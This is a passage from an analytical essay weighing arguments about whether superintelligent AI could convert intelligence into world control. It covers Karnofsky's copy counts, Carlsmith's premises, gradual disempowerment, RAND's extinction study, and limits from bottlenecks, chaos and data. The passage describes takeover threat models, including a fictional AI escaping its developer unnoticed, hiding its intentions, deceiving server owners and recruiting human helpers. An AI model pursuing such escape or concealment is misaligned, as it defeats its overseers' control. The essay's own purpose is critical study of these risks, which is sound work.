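| Month | 20 months |
| Year | 21 years |
| Ten years | 400 years |

Yudkowsky expects growth roughly as in the first row, or faster. Hanson expects that in every row, rivals would copy the project's methods long before the project catches up. Another difficulty is that "capacity" here has to include factories, laboratories and power stations, and software that doubles its own skill every month doesn't automatically double the number of machines it runs on.

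A fast enough AI may not need to match the whole economy, though, as long as it is far enough ahead when it acts. Speed matters here because it leaves people less time to respond. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as a feared pathway because an AI might help build much stronger versions of itself before people understood it, which would limit their chances of containing or monitoring it.

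Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) makes the broadest case involving a single AI system. They argue that companies train AI systems without designing what goes on inside them, and so can't control what goals a superintelligence would end up with. It would have uses for the Earth's matter and energy that leave no room for people. The argument's last step, that people would lose the resulting conflict, is the only one that concerns power.

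The arguments that intelligence becomes power rely partly on an AI's speed and the ability to copy it, and partly on human ignorance. The argument from ignorance is that people can guard only against moves they can imagine, so a better thinker has the most room to do things they would have called impossible in fields they understand poorly, such as biology or the human mind. The AI would start with its developer's chips and a network connection, and everything after that would come from other people's labour, trust and existing industry.

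The argument from ignorance is a fair warning against confidence, since nobody can list what a much better biologist would find. But ignorance doesn't favour either side, because people who don't know a field's limits can't assume those limits are far away. A move that nobody has imagined may remain unavailable however much thought goes into it.

### Hundreds of millions of workers

In his essay on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky supposes that an AI can do roughly what a person working remotely can do, without assuming that it is vastly intelligent. He then asks how many copies of it there would be. He takes his numbers from a report by Ajeya Cotra that uses comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need.

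Karnofsky assumes that training the system takes 10^30 operations (single steps of arithmetic on a chip) and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. Once training ends, the developer still has the chips. If it uses as much computing power to run the system as it took to train it, the number of copies it can run for a year is:

10^30 ÷ (10^14 per second × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds in a year) ≈ 3 × 10^8

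That is about 300 million copies. Karnofsky points out that this is more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, more than a hundred times the United States armed forces, including reserves, and between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population. He assumed that running each copy takes about a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate. Using her estimate and keeping his other assumptions would still give 30 million copies.

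Dario Amodei, the head of an AI company, gives a later estimate in *The Adolescence of Technology* that has fewer instances but also includes their speed. He expects that by around 2027 developers could use the hardware that trained a powerful model to run millions of instances of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. At 10 times human speed, a million instances would do as much thinking as ten million people. Amodei adds that the response time of the physical world, or of other software, may slow them down.

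In this argument, the AI starts with chips its developer has already bought and gains more resources through ordinary business. Karnofsky expects copies of the AI to earn money that pays for more hardware. He also expects people to put AI throughout the economy because it is profitable, perhaps including direct control of robots and weapons. He thinks the danger may be greater if people hold back and run only a few human-level AIs, because a single escaped system could then multiply across the world's many computers with little competition. He describes this situation as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", a phrase he borrows from the researcher Carl Shulman.

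He agrees that switching off the servers would make things harder for the AIs, but thinks a large population of AIs could probably find somewhere safe to run, with the help of human allies or by deceiving the company that owns the machines. This is the least certain part of his argument, and he calls his account of it speculative.

A more basic assumption is that the copies act together. Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and he leaves the reason to other essays. When someone objects that rival companies and governments would each have their own AIs, he answers that only the total on each side matters. He is right if all the AIs are on one side. But citizens outnumber their government in every country, and most governments survive, because citizens disagree, don't trust one another and can't easily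 tell who else would join a revolt. Copies of one system might coordinate much more easily than citizens do, but systems from competing companies, with different training and instructions, might not.

His comparison with civil wars supports part of his case. People can quickly start fighting once they see that enough others will join. A long period of good behaviour by many AIs would therefore be weak evidence that they would never revolt.

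### Capable, planning and aware

Carlsmith also argues from many systems, but he states more exactly what each one must be like. First, it must be highly skilled at tasks that bring power. Second, it must make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world, which he calls agentic planning. Third, that model must represent with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people, which he calls strategic awareness.

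Each condition rules out some systems that might otherwise seem threatening. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins better than any biologist could give its users great power, but it doesn't make plans. A chess program plans, but it models only the board, so its plans can't involve the building it runs in. When asked, a system may accurately describe how governments fall without ever acting on that knowledge.

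Companies and governments give these systems access, money and authority because they want to use them. Carlsmith also says he focuses less on very rapid improvement than some other writers do. His argument requires that some deployed systems seek power in ways nobody intended, together causing over a trillion dollars of damage, and that people then fail to stop the problem from growing.

In 2021 he gave his six premises probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent, each on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. Multiplied together, they give his overall figure of about 5 percent. The second 40 percent is the probability that high-impact power-seeking leads to the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone. So he thought it somewhat more likely than not that people would keep or regain control, even after AI systems had done a trillion dollars of damage in pursuit of power.

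These are one careful person's guesses, as he says himself, and he later raised the total. But although he takes the danger seriously, he did not assume the AIs would certainly win, even when he supposed they had capability, plans, strategic awareness and a place in the economy.

He also admits a weakness in the background picture. The most powerful human actors are groups with technology, such as countries and corporations, and it is debatable how much of human dominance comes from intelligence and how much from culture, technology and trade. He answers that AIs could also form groups and use technology. That seems right, but it leaves open whether they could do so without people's permission.

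### Power that people give away

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe how people could lose control without anyone taking it from them. They start by observing that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on humans. Firms depend on workers and customers, governments on taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas on people to pass them on.

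If AI comes to do these jobs better and more cheaply, people will be needed less. A government that gets most of its revenue from automated firms has less reason to listen to its voters, as some governments with large oil revenues do now. These changes also reinforce one another, since automated firms can lobby for laws that suit them and AI-made media can shape what voters think of those laws. Anyone who refuses to take part falls behind, as when a company that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't.

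In this account, people supply every resource the AI systems gain, one contract or law at a time. The systems have to be better value than a person in enough jobs, but they don't need a hidden goal or a plan to control the world. That is a much lower requirement than Bostrom's.

*Gradual Disempowerment* therefore accepts most of what sceptics such as Patel say about authority and trust, but if power comes from institutions, institutions can hand it to AI. The sceptic has to reply that people would notice and take it back. Owners can replace a system, legislatures can require human decisions, and voters can punish governments that ignore them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues more formally that delegation alone doesn't amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights and the ability to replace the systems they delegate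 to. The loss becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to reverse it.

Kulveit and colleagues expect those ways of regaining control to weaken too, since courts and legislatures would depend on the same systems. How quickly that would happen depends on politics. The argument assumes competition so strong that no large country can keep people in charge and still prosper. This is far from certain, since countries do sometimes give up some prosperity to keep control of things they care about, such as food production and defence. But the argument doesn't depend on any unexplained power of thought, which makes it the hardest of these arguments to dismiss as fantasy.

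### The charge of hand-waving

David Chapman, a former AI researcher, argues in *Better Without AI* (2023) that superintelligence should frighten people only to the extent that it gives an AI superpowers. He complains that writers on the danger name powers such as "hacking" or "persuasion" but never examine them in detail. He thinks people could protect themselves against specific harms if these writers said exactly what an AI would be able to do.

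Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, makes a harsher version of the argument. In his first draft, which the Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper?* (2024) summarises, he finds three connected fallacies in what he calls doomer scenarios. The first is supposing that a machine could have general intelligence like a person's, the second is giving machines human-like goals and a wish to survive, and the third concerns the power of "superior calculating intelligence". In the version published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Mueller calls the third the fallacy of omnipotence, the assumption that an AI which out-calculates people will thereby gain unlimited power over physical resources and social institutions.

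Hardly any of the people Mueller opposes claim unlimited power, but his complaint also applies to more limited claims. Bostrom's six superpowers name results. "Social manipulation", for example, means that the AI gets people to do what it wants, but this leaves open whether any sequence of words would work on a suspicious guard. The complaint applies much less to Karnofsky, who says where his workers come from and how many there are, or to Kulveit and colleagues, who describe familiar things such as lobbying and tax revenue.

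In 2022, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, published a useful criticism of the standard argument. She accepts that intelligence helps in gaining power but points out that money, allies, social standing and visible trustworthiness help too. AI systems may start with very little of these. The argument assumes that a difference in intelligence eventually outweighs all other differences, and she knows of no reason to believe that.

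She separates two theories that are easy to confuse. Suppose Charlotte is more intelligent than David, but David has more control overall. The first theory is that whoever has more control now will tend to have an even larger share later, which would favour David. The second is that the more intelligent person's share will grow even if it starts smaller. The argument for AI takeover depends on the second theory, and evidence that the rich get richer supports only the first.

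Grace also thinks people should compare an AI with large groups of humans, not with one person. The Manhattan Project needed about a hundred thousand people and several years to build the first atomic bombs, even though John von Neumann, whom colleagues regarded as almost inhumanly clever, worked on it. She says that anyone who expects an AI slightly smarter than one person to invent better weapons than humanity can is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand. Karnofsky can easily answer this objection by positing a hundred thousand copies of the AI, but Bostrom's scenario starts with a single seed AI, which would first have to become something much larger.

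She also argues that people would have AI tools of their own in the meantime, so an independent AI would be competing with people who use the best available software. It might then keep a clear advantage only where events move too fast for a person to consult a tool. She adds that people would hesitate to employ systems whose aims they can't check, even very able ones, which would slow the growth of the AIs' influence.

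She thinks AI systems that together were as capable as a million present-day civilizations could probably take over, but systems that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't. Her best guess is that AIs would be better than people at learning from humanity's stored knowledge and at coordinating. So she disagrees with Yudkowsky mainly about how much total thinking the AIs do, how much of it serves their own ends, and how long people have to adjust while it grows.

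### The reply from chess

Yudkowsky answered the demand for details in 2008, years before Chapman and Mueller wrote. He asked what he believes when he believes that Garry Kasparov is a better chess player than "Mr. G", an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky isn't strong enough at chess to tell their moves apart, so he would guess the same next move for either player. But he does expect the game to end in one of the many positions where Kasparov has won, so his belief has definite content.

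His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can predict that they will arrive, even though he can't predict a single turn. In both cases he knows the person's goal and has reason to think they can reach it. The argument is that we can likewise predict that a superintelligence would beat us without being able to say how.

This is logically correct, and it means a critic can't fairly demand to see the winning plan in full, because anybody who could produce it would already be as good a strategist as the superintelligence. But Yudkowsky has grounds for confidence about Kasparov that he doesn't have about AI.

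Kasparov had beaten grandmasters many times under the same conditions, while no AI has ever contested control of the world. The rules of chess also fix what each side may do, so Mr. G can't add a rook, call in another grandmaster or take the board away. The two players start with equal pieces, and a champion who gives up enough of them before the first move will lose to an amateur. In the modest-start claim, the AI begins with an internet connection, while humanity has every army, factory and power station on Earth.

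The airport example has the same gap. The passenger knows that a road leads to the airport. If floods have washed out the only bridge, the friend's driving skill is no reason to expect them to arrive. We can also predict that a thermostat will keep a room at 20 degrees without knowing when the heating will come on, but the prediction fails on a night too cold for the heater.

A defender can reply that fixed rules protect the weaker player, because they stop the stronger one from making a move that nobody has thought of. The real world has no complete rule book, and Yudkowsky and Soares think this favours the better thinker. It may, but it also favours whoever can reach the power switch, and that advantage exists before the AI has found any unexpected move.

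The chess reply therefore shows that one can reasonably predict victory without specifying a plan if the sides start from roughly comparable positions, or if the gap in skill is known to be large enough to outweigh the difference. Karnofsky tries to make the forces comparable by counting copies of the AI, while Kulveit and colleagues describe people giving up their own advantages one by one. Either argument would repair the chess reply, but both do so by giving the AI resources in addition to its intelligence.

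### Scenarios with the steps filled in

Some writers have answered the demand for detail by writing out a full scenario. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* devotes its middle part to a fictional AI called Sable, which a company sets to work on famous mathematical problems using an enormous number of chips. Sable starts well short of the vast superintelligence the book warns about. It escapes its developer's control unnoticed and acquires money and human helpers. A pandemic follows, and the survivors come to rely on AI for medicine and labour. Eventually machines can do everything people did, and humanity dies out.

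Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer this story as a forecast. In line with the chess reply, they think the ending is much easier to predict than the path. The story does answer the objection that nobody can even imagine such a path. It also shows which steps are difficult. Sable must avoid detection while it does many things in the outside world, including things that people have strong reasons to watch for. Its developer and all the rival companies and governments must fail to react in time. After the pandemic, a damaged economy must still produce enough chips, power and robots for the machines to manage alone. Each step succeeds in the story because its writers decide what happens, including who notices what.

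In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that works on national security, tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively a threat to humanity's survival. Michael Vermeer, the report's lead author, gives the reasoning behind the hypothesis in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, where he writes that humans may be too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for anything to kill them all. The study is a written analysis that nobody played out as a game, although The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) refers to simulations.

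The team examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate damage to the climate. It could not find a plausible way for nuclear war to kill everyone. It could not rule out extinction from the other two, though both would be extremely difficult to carry out. Part of the reason is that a disaster that killed 99.99 percent of eight billion people would still leave 800,000 alive, and something would have to keep pursuing them to cause extinction.

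From these cases the team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction: the aim of doing so, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to hide its actions for long enough and persuade people to help, and the ability to keep running without people to maintain it. Vermeer writes that the attempt would fail if any one were missing, but he also thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, even by accident.

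Only persuading and hiding are clearly matters of intelligence. Controlling physical systems depends on access. The Sociable reports that the team found an AI could cause considerable devastation if it had enough access to critical systems and the authority to make decisions. Surviving without people requires an industry that runs itself, which nobody has today.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* identifies a serious limitation in the study. The RAND team asks how an AI could kill everyone while people are still free to resist. The Observatory, a group that campaigns on such risks, replies that the AI would take control first. People would probably never regain control, so the AI would have "billions of years" to do whatever it wanted and could make people do much of the work. The difficulty of reaching the last survivors would therefore hardly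 matter.

This is a good answer to the part of the report about survivors, but it leaves out how the AI takes control, which is the step in dispute. Sienicki and Sienicki treat extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilization and permanent disempowerment as separate outcomes, and argue that each step toward any of them needs its own evidence. Evidence that an AI could do severe damage, for example, doesn't show that people would fail to intervene. The RAND team showed that extinction is very hard to cause, but that leaves open whether people would stay in charge.

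Splitting a scenario into steps can also mislead. A route with five steps, each with an even chance of success, succeeds about 3 percent of the time. A critic may consider only that figure, but a defender of the modest-start claim will say that there are many routes and the AI needs only one. With 20 such independent routes, the chance that at least one works is 47 percent.

The routes aren't independent, though. If all 20 share a single step, such as staying unnoticed until it is too late to respond, the chance falls to 36 percent, and adding more routes can never raise it above 50 percent, the chance of that step. These numbers are invented, and Axios is right that nobody has a scientific way to determine the real odds. But the arithmetic shows that the steps many routes share deserve the most attention. Sable, Bostrom's seed AI and the AI that the RAND team imagined all have to hide their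 intentions from people who may be looking and keep their machines running once people stop helping.

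## Limits that better thinking may not remove

Even an AI that nobody had noticed would have to wait for cells to grow, parts to arrive and people to answer messages. It would lack information that nobody had collected, and it might face problems that extra thought would hardly help to solve. These are the main reasons to expect diminishing returns to intelligence, meaning that beyond some point each gain in capability achieves less than the one before.

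### Waiting for the world

Suppose a project takes ten years, and a share p of that time goes on thinking: reading, designing, calculating, deciding what to try next. The rest goes on things that happen at their own pace, such as growing cells or pouring concrete. If thinking becomes s times faster and nothing else changes, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The total time a task takes is the time spent waiting, which stays the same, plus the time spent thinking, which shrinks as thinking gets faster. Computer engineers call this relationship Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much extra processors will speed up a program.

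| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (p = 0.5) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% (p = 0.9) | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% (p = 0.99) | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

When thinking is infinitely fast, p/s falls to zero and only the waiting is left. With p = 0.5, the speed-up is 1/0.5 = 2, so the ten-year project still takes five years. With p = 0.9, the speed-up is 1/0.1 = 10, and the project takes one year.

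Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), treats the same problem in the language of economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He proposes asking in the same way about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in each task, and about how soon they would arrive. He lists five things that may hold an intelligent system back:

- *The speed of the outside world.* Cells, animals, machines and people take time to respond, and many experiments have to follow one another.
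- *Missing data.* Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- *Intrinsic complexity.* Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- *Constraints from humans.* Laws, habits and fears have held back technologies that work, such as nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- *Physical laws.* Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

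Even so, he guesses that powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, making it about ten times faster. If faster thinking were the only cause, then by the formula, thinking would have to take up at least 90 percent of the time biological research now takes. That may be hard to believe, because researchers also have to wait for slow processes such as the growth of cell cultures.

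He answers that many of the long delays happened because nobody had the right idea. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. He estimates that more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one discovery of this importance a year. A small number of people make these discoveries, often more than one each, which suggests skill more than luck. On this view, the years before somebody has the idea count as thinking time, even if the laboratories are busy. CRISPR is a good example, but he picked it knowing how it turned out. Such examples leave out ideas that looked just as promising but failed in the laboratory, and only an experiment could have ruled those out.

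The formula also assumes that the waiting time is fixed, but it can be shortened. Amodei expects AI to choose better experiments, so that the first round narrows down what the second has to test, and to develop laboratory methods that replace slow work on animals. Many clinical trials are long because the drugs barely work. If a drug has twice the effect, a trial needs only about a quarter as many patients to detect it. If better design cut the waiting to a fifth, infinitely fast thinking would speed up the half-and-half project by a factor of 10 instead of 2. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader doubts that anyone could be confident that most of his bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided. Amodei would partly agree. He expects intelligence to find ways around many of them over time, and calls only limits such as physical laws absolute.

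Running projects in parallel helps too, but it increases how much gets done more than how soon any one project is finished. A chain of experiments in which each depends on the last takes a minimum time, no matter how many other chains run beside it. This explains why Amodei, in the same essay, is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one, even though the average pace would be similar.

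In a conflict between an AI and humanity, both sides also have to wait for things to be built. Suppose each needs a machine that takes two years to design and two to build. People would have it in four years, and an AI that designs it in an afternoon would have it in about two. That is only a factor of 2 in the table, but a two-year lead could be decisive in an arms race. However, people may already have what they need, and they would have two years to notice the construction. So waiting is a serious obstacle for an AI that has to build up secretly from very little, but a much smaller one for an AI that people have already equipped.

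### When thinking can replace equipment

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, build a similar limit into a model of the economy. They divide production into a physical part and an intelligence part. The intelligence part covers everything that people or machines can do without being physically present. A car factory, for example, needs both machines and something to control them. The model's results depend on how easily one part can replace the other.

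In a simple version where the two parts count equally and replace each other poorly, output is 2PI/(P + I). If P stays at 1, raising I from 1 to 10 raises output from 1 to 1.8, and no amount of intelligence can raise it above 2. These are the same figures as in the first row of the table. If the two parts are perfect substitutes, output is their average. With P still at 1, raising I to 10 gives 5.5 and raising it to 100 gives 50.5, and output has no ceiling.

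Kording and Marinescu assume that the two parts are poor substitutes for each other, and they take their figure for this from research on labour and capital in manufacturing. The ceiling follows from that assumption, so their model can't show whether a ceiling exists. They acknowledge this, and say they want to shift the debate from outcomes to a number that economists could measure. The ceiling also holds only while P stays fixed, and an AI that can pay or persuade people to build robots can raise P.

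Amodei himself doesn't think such limits rule out a takeover. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he imagines a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, that can take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. He thinks such a country of AIs would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. He considers its lack of bodies the best objection, and answers that it could take control of existing robots and self-driving cars or design new ones. He adds that people already do many things for people they have never met.

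This is consistent with his earlier essay. The human constraints on his list bind an AI that respects laws and people's wishes, and he says in the essay that an AI which doesn't is a separate problem. He made a similar distinction in a later interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, saying that intelligence has a very high ceiling in chess or Go but that many things limit it in the real world. He added that an AI which didn't have to care about people could perhaps build its own factories. His ten-fold estimate for curing diseases therefore applies only to a cooperative AI. A hostile one would face fewer constraints and more opposition, so we can't use the estimate to predict how fast it could act.

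### Chaos

In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose that the error in a forecast doubles every T days, starts at size e, and makes the forecast useless once it reaches size E. The forecast then lasts for

T × log₂(E/e) days

Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely makes the initial error e a thousand times smaller. The error then has to double only about ten more times to reach the same size (2^10 = 1,024). If errors double every two days, the forecast stays useful for about 20 more days, and a millionfold improvement adds about 40. Amodei gives the example of three bodies, such as stars, that move under one another's gravity. He thinks even an incredibly powerful AI could in general predict their paths only slightly further ahead than people and computers can today.

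Thinking can't replace measurements of the atmosphere, because somebody has to build the instruments and put them in place. But this limit applies in full only to a forecaster who already has a correct model of the atmosphere and enough computing power to run it. Forecasters who misunderstand the atmosphere can still improve a great deal by thinking harder.

Control doesn't always require prediction, either. A cyclist can't predict the next gust of wind but stays upright by correcting for each one. If a controller measures a chaotic system and corrects its course once in the time an error takes to double, the error never gets much beyond twice the measurement error. The corrections can also be small, because small changes to a chaotic system have large effects. An AI that couldn't forecast an election six months ahead might still influence the result by watching the polls and changing its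 messages every day.

Feedback, though, works only if the controller can observe and act fast enough to keep up, opponents don't cut off either channel, and the controller can survive its mistakes. An AI that proceeds by trial and error doesn't have to rely on a forecast, as it would in a single irreversible attack, but its errors may give it away. Feedback is therefore a good way to deal with chaos when a system has a lot of access and tolerant overseers, but a poor one when it can send only a single message.

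Chaos affects people as well, but in the modest-start case it would hinder the AI more. An AI that begins with an internet connection needs many uncertain things to go well, while people need only keep what they have.

### Problems with too many possibilities

Some problems are hard even when all the information is available. A delivery driver who wants the shortest round trip through 20 places has about 60 million billion routes to choose from. If each item added to a problem doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time, because ten doublings multiply the work by about a thousand. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve every case of such problems quickly, but nobody has proved it.

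This is a weak objection to superintelligence, because hardly anybody needs the perfect answer to every case. Drivers do well with a route that is a few percent too long. Clever methods also don't have to check routes one by one. In 2006, mathematicians found a tour of 85,900 points and proved that it was the shortest by ruling out enormous groups of routes at once. The theory is about the worst cases, so better thinking could still help a great deal with ordinary ones.

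Hard problems matter more as a limit when people use them for protection. A modern encryption key can take any of 2^256 values, a number with 78 digits, and no mind could find the right one by guessing. Encryption protects a bank only if the method has no hidden flaw and the attacker has no easier way in. An AI might find the key on a badly secured computer, or persuade an employee to hand it over.

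### Can anyone take a shortcut to predicting a society?

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, extends this kind of limit to human affairs. A system is "computationally irreducible" if nobody can predict what it will do faster than by letting it run. The review claims that social dynamics, market reactions and knock-on effects in ecosystems are all computationally irreducible. It concludes that a superintelligence trying to steer civilization would face the same uncertainties as a human planner, "just with more computational resources to waste on unsolvable problems".

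Computer scientists can prove that some programs have no general shortcut, but the review offers no such proof for markets or societies. Even if the details of a society are irreducible, its totals may still be predictable. An insurer can't predict which drivers will crash next year but can estimate fairly well how many will. Someone who wants to cause a bank run needs to know only whether enough depositors will believe a rumour. Amodei sympathizes with the sceptics here and suspects that an economy is a bit like a chaotic system that people have to manage in a mostly decentralized way. He also reports the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's counterargument that companies such as Walmart and Uber are starting to understand consumers better than any decentralized process could.

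The review has a better argument, which is that people in markets and societies also predict and steer, so an AI that interfered with them would be in a game against many other players. Unlike the weather, investors react to forecasts. If an AI worked out how investors behave and traded on it, they would change their behaviour, and its data would be out of date. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that chess players also react to one another, and the better player still wins. But that depends on the other side falling so far behind that it stops learning from its losses, which may be harder to bring about against millions of people with their own AI systems than against one chess player.

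### More data or a better algorithm?

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argues that data limit prediction more than the algorithm does. He starts from Bostrom's formula for an AI that improves itself, dI/dt = O/R, where I is the system's intelligence, O is the effort put into improving it, and R is its resistance to improvement. If the AI does the work itself, O grows in proportion to I, and if R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. But an AI would presumably find the easy improvements first, so R may grow too. If O and R both grow in proportion to I, intelligence increases by a constant amount each month. Starting from 1, an AI that doubles its intelligence every month reaches 1,024 after ten months, while one that gains 1 a month reaches 11.

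To find out whether resistance does rise, Benthall looks at prediction, which hacking and manipulating people both require. An ideal reasoner follows Bayes' rule:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

Here H is a hypothesis and D is the data. P(H), the prior, is how probable the reasoner thought the hypothesis before it saw the data, and P(H|D) is how probable it should think the hypothesis afterwards. P(D|H) is how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true, and P(D) is how probable they were overall. Benthall finds four ways to predict better:

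- *Calculate more accurately.* No system can do better than applying the rule perfectly.
- *Calculate faster.* The hardware sets a limit.
- *Start with a better prior.* An AI can't do this by thought alone, because the prior is by definition what it believed before learning anything from the data.
- *Get better data.* There is no known limit, but the data have to come from outside.

Suppose, for example, that a coin is equally likely to be fair or biased to land heads 60 percent of the time. After three heads in a row, a perfect reasoner would assign a 63 percent probability to the coin being biased, and more intelligence would not justify a higher figure. If the coin is biased, the reasoner will typically need around 150 tosses to become 95 percent sure of it.

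Benthall is right about cases like this, in which the reasoner already knows all the hypotheses, but scientists often don't. A new hypothesis that explains old data can improve prediction without another measurement, and his list doesn't properly account for this. For example, nothing new had to happen in nature for somebody to see what CRISPR was good for. His first two limits also leave open how far people, or present-day AI systems, fall short of perfect calculation, and the gap may be huge.

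He says his argument isn't decisive. It applies to an AI that improves itself by rewriting its own code, and he provisionally accepts Bostrom's claim that a sufficient lead in intelligence would bring control of the world. His argument gives good reason to doubt that an AI could become superintelligent while cut off from the outside world, but an AI on the internet can read, buy measurements and run experiments on the people it talks to.

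### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor bring several of these limits together in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They argue that the property to worry about is power, the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. Human power has grown enormously, to the point of altering the planet's climate, while human biology, including the brain, has hardly changed. The growth came from knowledge, tools and technology, and Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among the tools.

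They therefore compare AI with people who use AI, rather than with people on their own, and see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. They admit that a person working with a chess program can hardly do better than let it choose every move, but they attribute this to the program's speed. Few tasks outside games need so much fast calculation. For those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools while people stay in charge of the whole plant.

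In slides for a talk, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan lists three kinds of limit on human ability, with an example of each:

- *Computational limits*, as in chess. People can't calculate enough, so a machine can leave them far behind.
- *Intrinsic limits*, as in writing. The task itself leaves little room for improvement on the best human work.
- *Knowledge limits*, as in medical research. Nobody has the necessary knowledge yet, and thinking faster doesn't supply it.

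Arvind Narayanan argues that most tasks aren't like chess, which the program AlphaZero learned in a few hours by playing against itself. He and Sayash Kapoor compare this with self-driving cars, which also improved through practice but took more than two decades because a mistake on a road can kill someone. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy often requires experiments on people, and they think societies probably will not, and should not, let AI developers scale these up rapidly.

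Intrinsic limits come partly from what the Knight First Amendment Institute essay calls "irreducible error", the mistakes that remain because events are partly random. If the best possible use of all the evidence gives a candidate a 70 percent chance of winning, even a perfect forecaster who picks that candidate will be wrong three times in ten. Narayanan and Kapoor think that human performance is already close to this limit in many areas. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Researchers have begun to test these predictions with experiments, which isn't possible for most claims in this debate.

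Narayanan and Kapoor then describe two steps towards catastrophe. Growing capability gives AI systems more power, and that power leads to a loss of human control. They accept that capability will probably keep increasing indefinitely, so preventing a loss of control means blocking one of these steps. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can block the first, so they try to ensure that even an arbitrarily powerful system will not act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical about giving AI the right values and want instead to stop capable systems from becoming powerful.

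They would do this with methods engineers already use. Each system would get only the access it needs for its job, people would audit it and watch for unusual behaviour, and automatic cut-outs would stop it if it crossed a set threshold. They don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would soon approve everything without checking.

This part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument describes what people can choose to do, so it holds only if they are willing to do it. They expect market pressure to help, since badly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth using, and they also want regulation. They leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and has its own dynamics. That is a large omission, since armies control more physical force than anyone else and may be under the most pressure to let machines decide quickly.

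### Where is the ceiling?

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid progress, replied in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He rejects the objection that intelligence cannot be placed on a single scale, saying that size has the same problem. It may be unclear whether a long, thin snake is bigger than a person, but a jumbo jet clearly is. Similarly, there may be no answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew.

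Alexander accepts that some error is irreducible but sees no reason to think people have already reached the limit. He suggests that in 1980 Narayanan and Kapoor would have taken professional pundits for the best possible forecasters. Then the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified "superforecasters" who did better, and later teams of superforecasters and new ways of combining their estimates did better still. Alexander would not expect evolution on the savannah to have produced perfect forecasters. Assuming that the present champion has reached the limit, he writes, is like watching the fastest human sprinter and concluding that nothing can go faster. He concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example and that the room for improvement there may be small.

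He responds to the driving example by pointing out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. If self-driving cars needed two decades, then AI learns much less from each example than people do, and he sees no reason to think this will always be true. He thinks better AI could need less data, perhaps even less than a person needs. His largest disagreement is about self-improvement. He expects that within 2 to 10 years AI will start improving itself so effectively that calculations based on today's systems will become irrelevant.

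In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that Alexander mostly doesn't address their argument. They say that many limits on an AI's power are, and should be, outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They also say they never meant irreducible error to be a fixed number, since better polling makes elections more predictable and better tools make people better forecasters. They count those tools as part of human ability, so they would expect the improvement since 1980. They claim that forecasting requires fairly little calculation, so trained people with simple software can already get nearly everything out of the available data.

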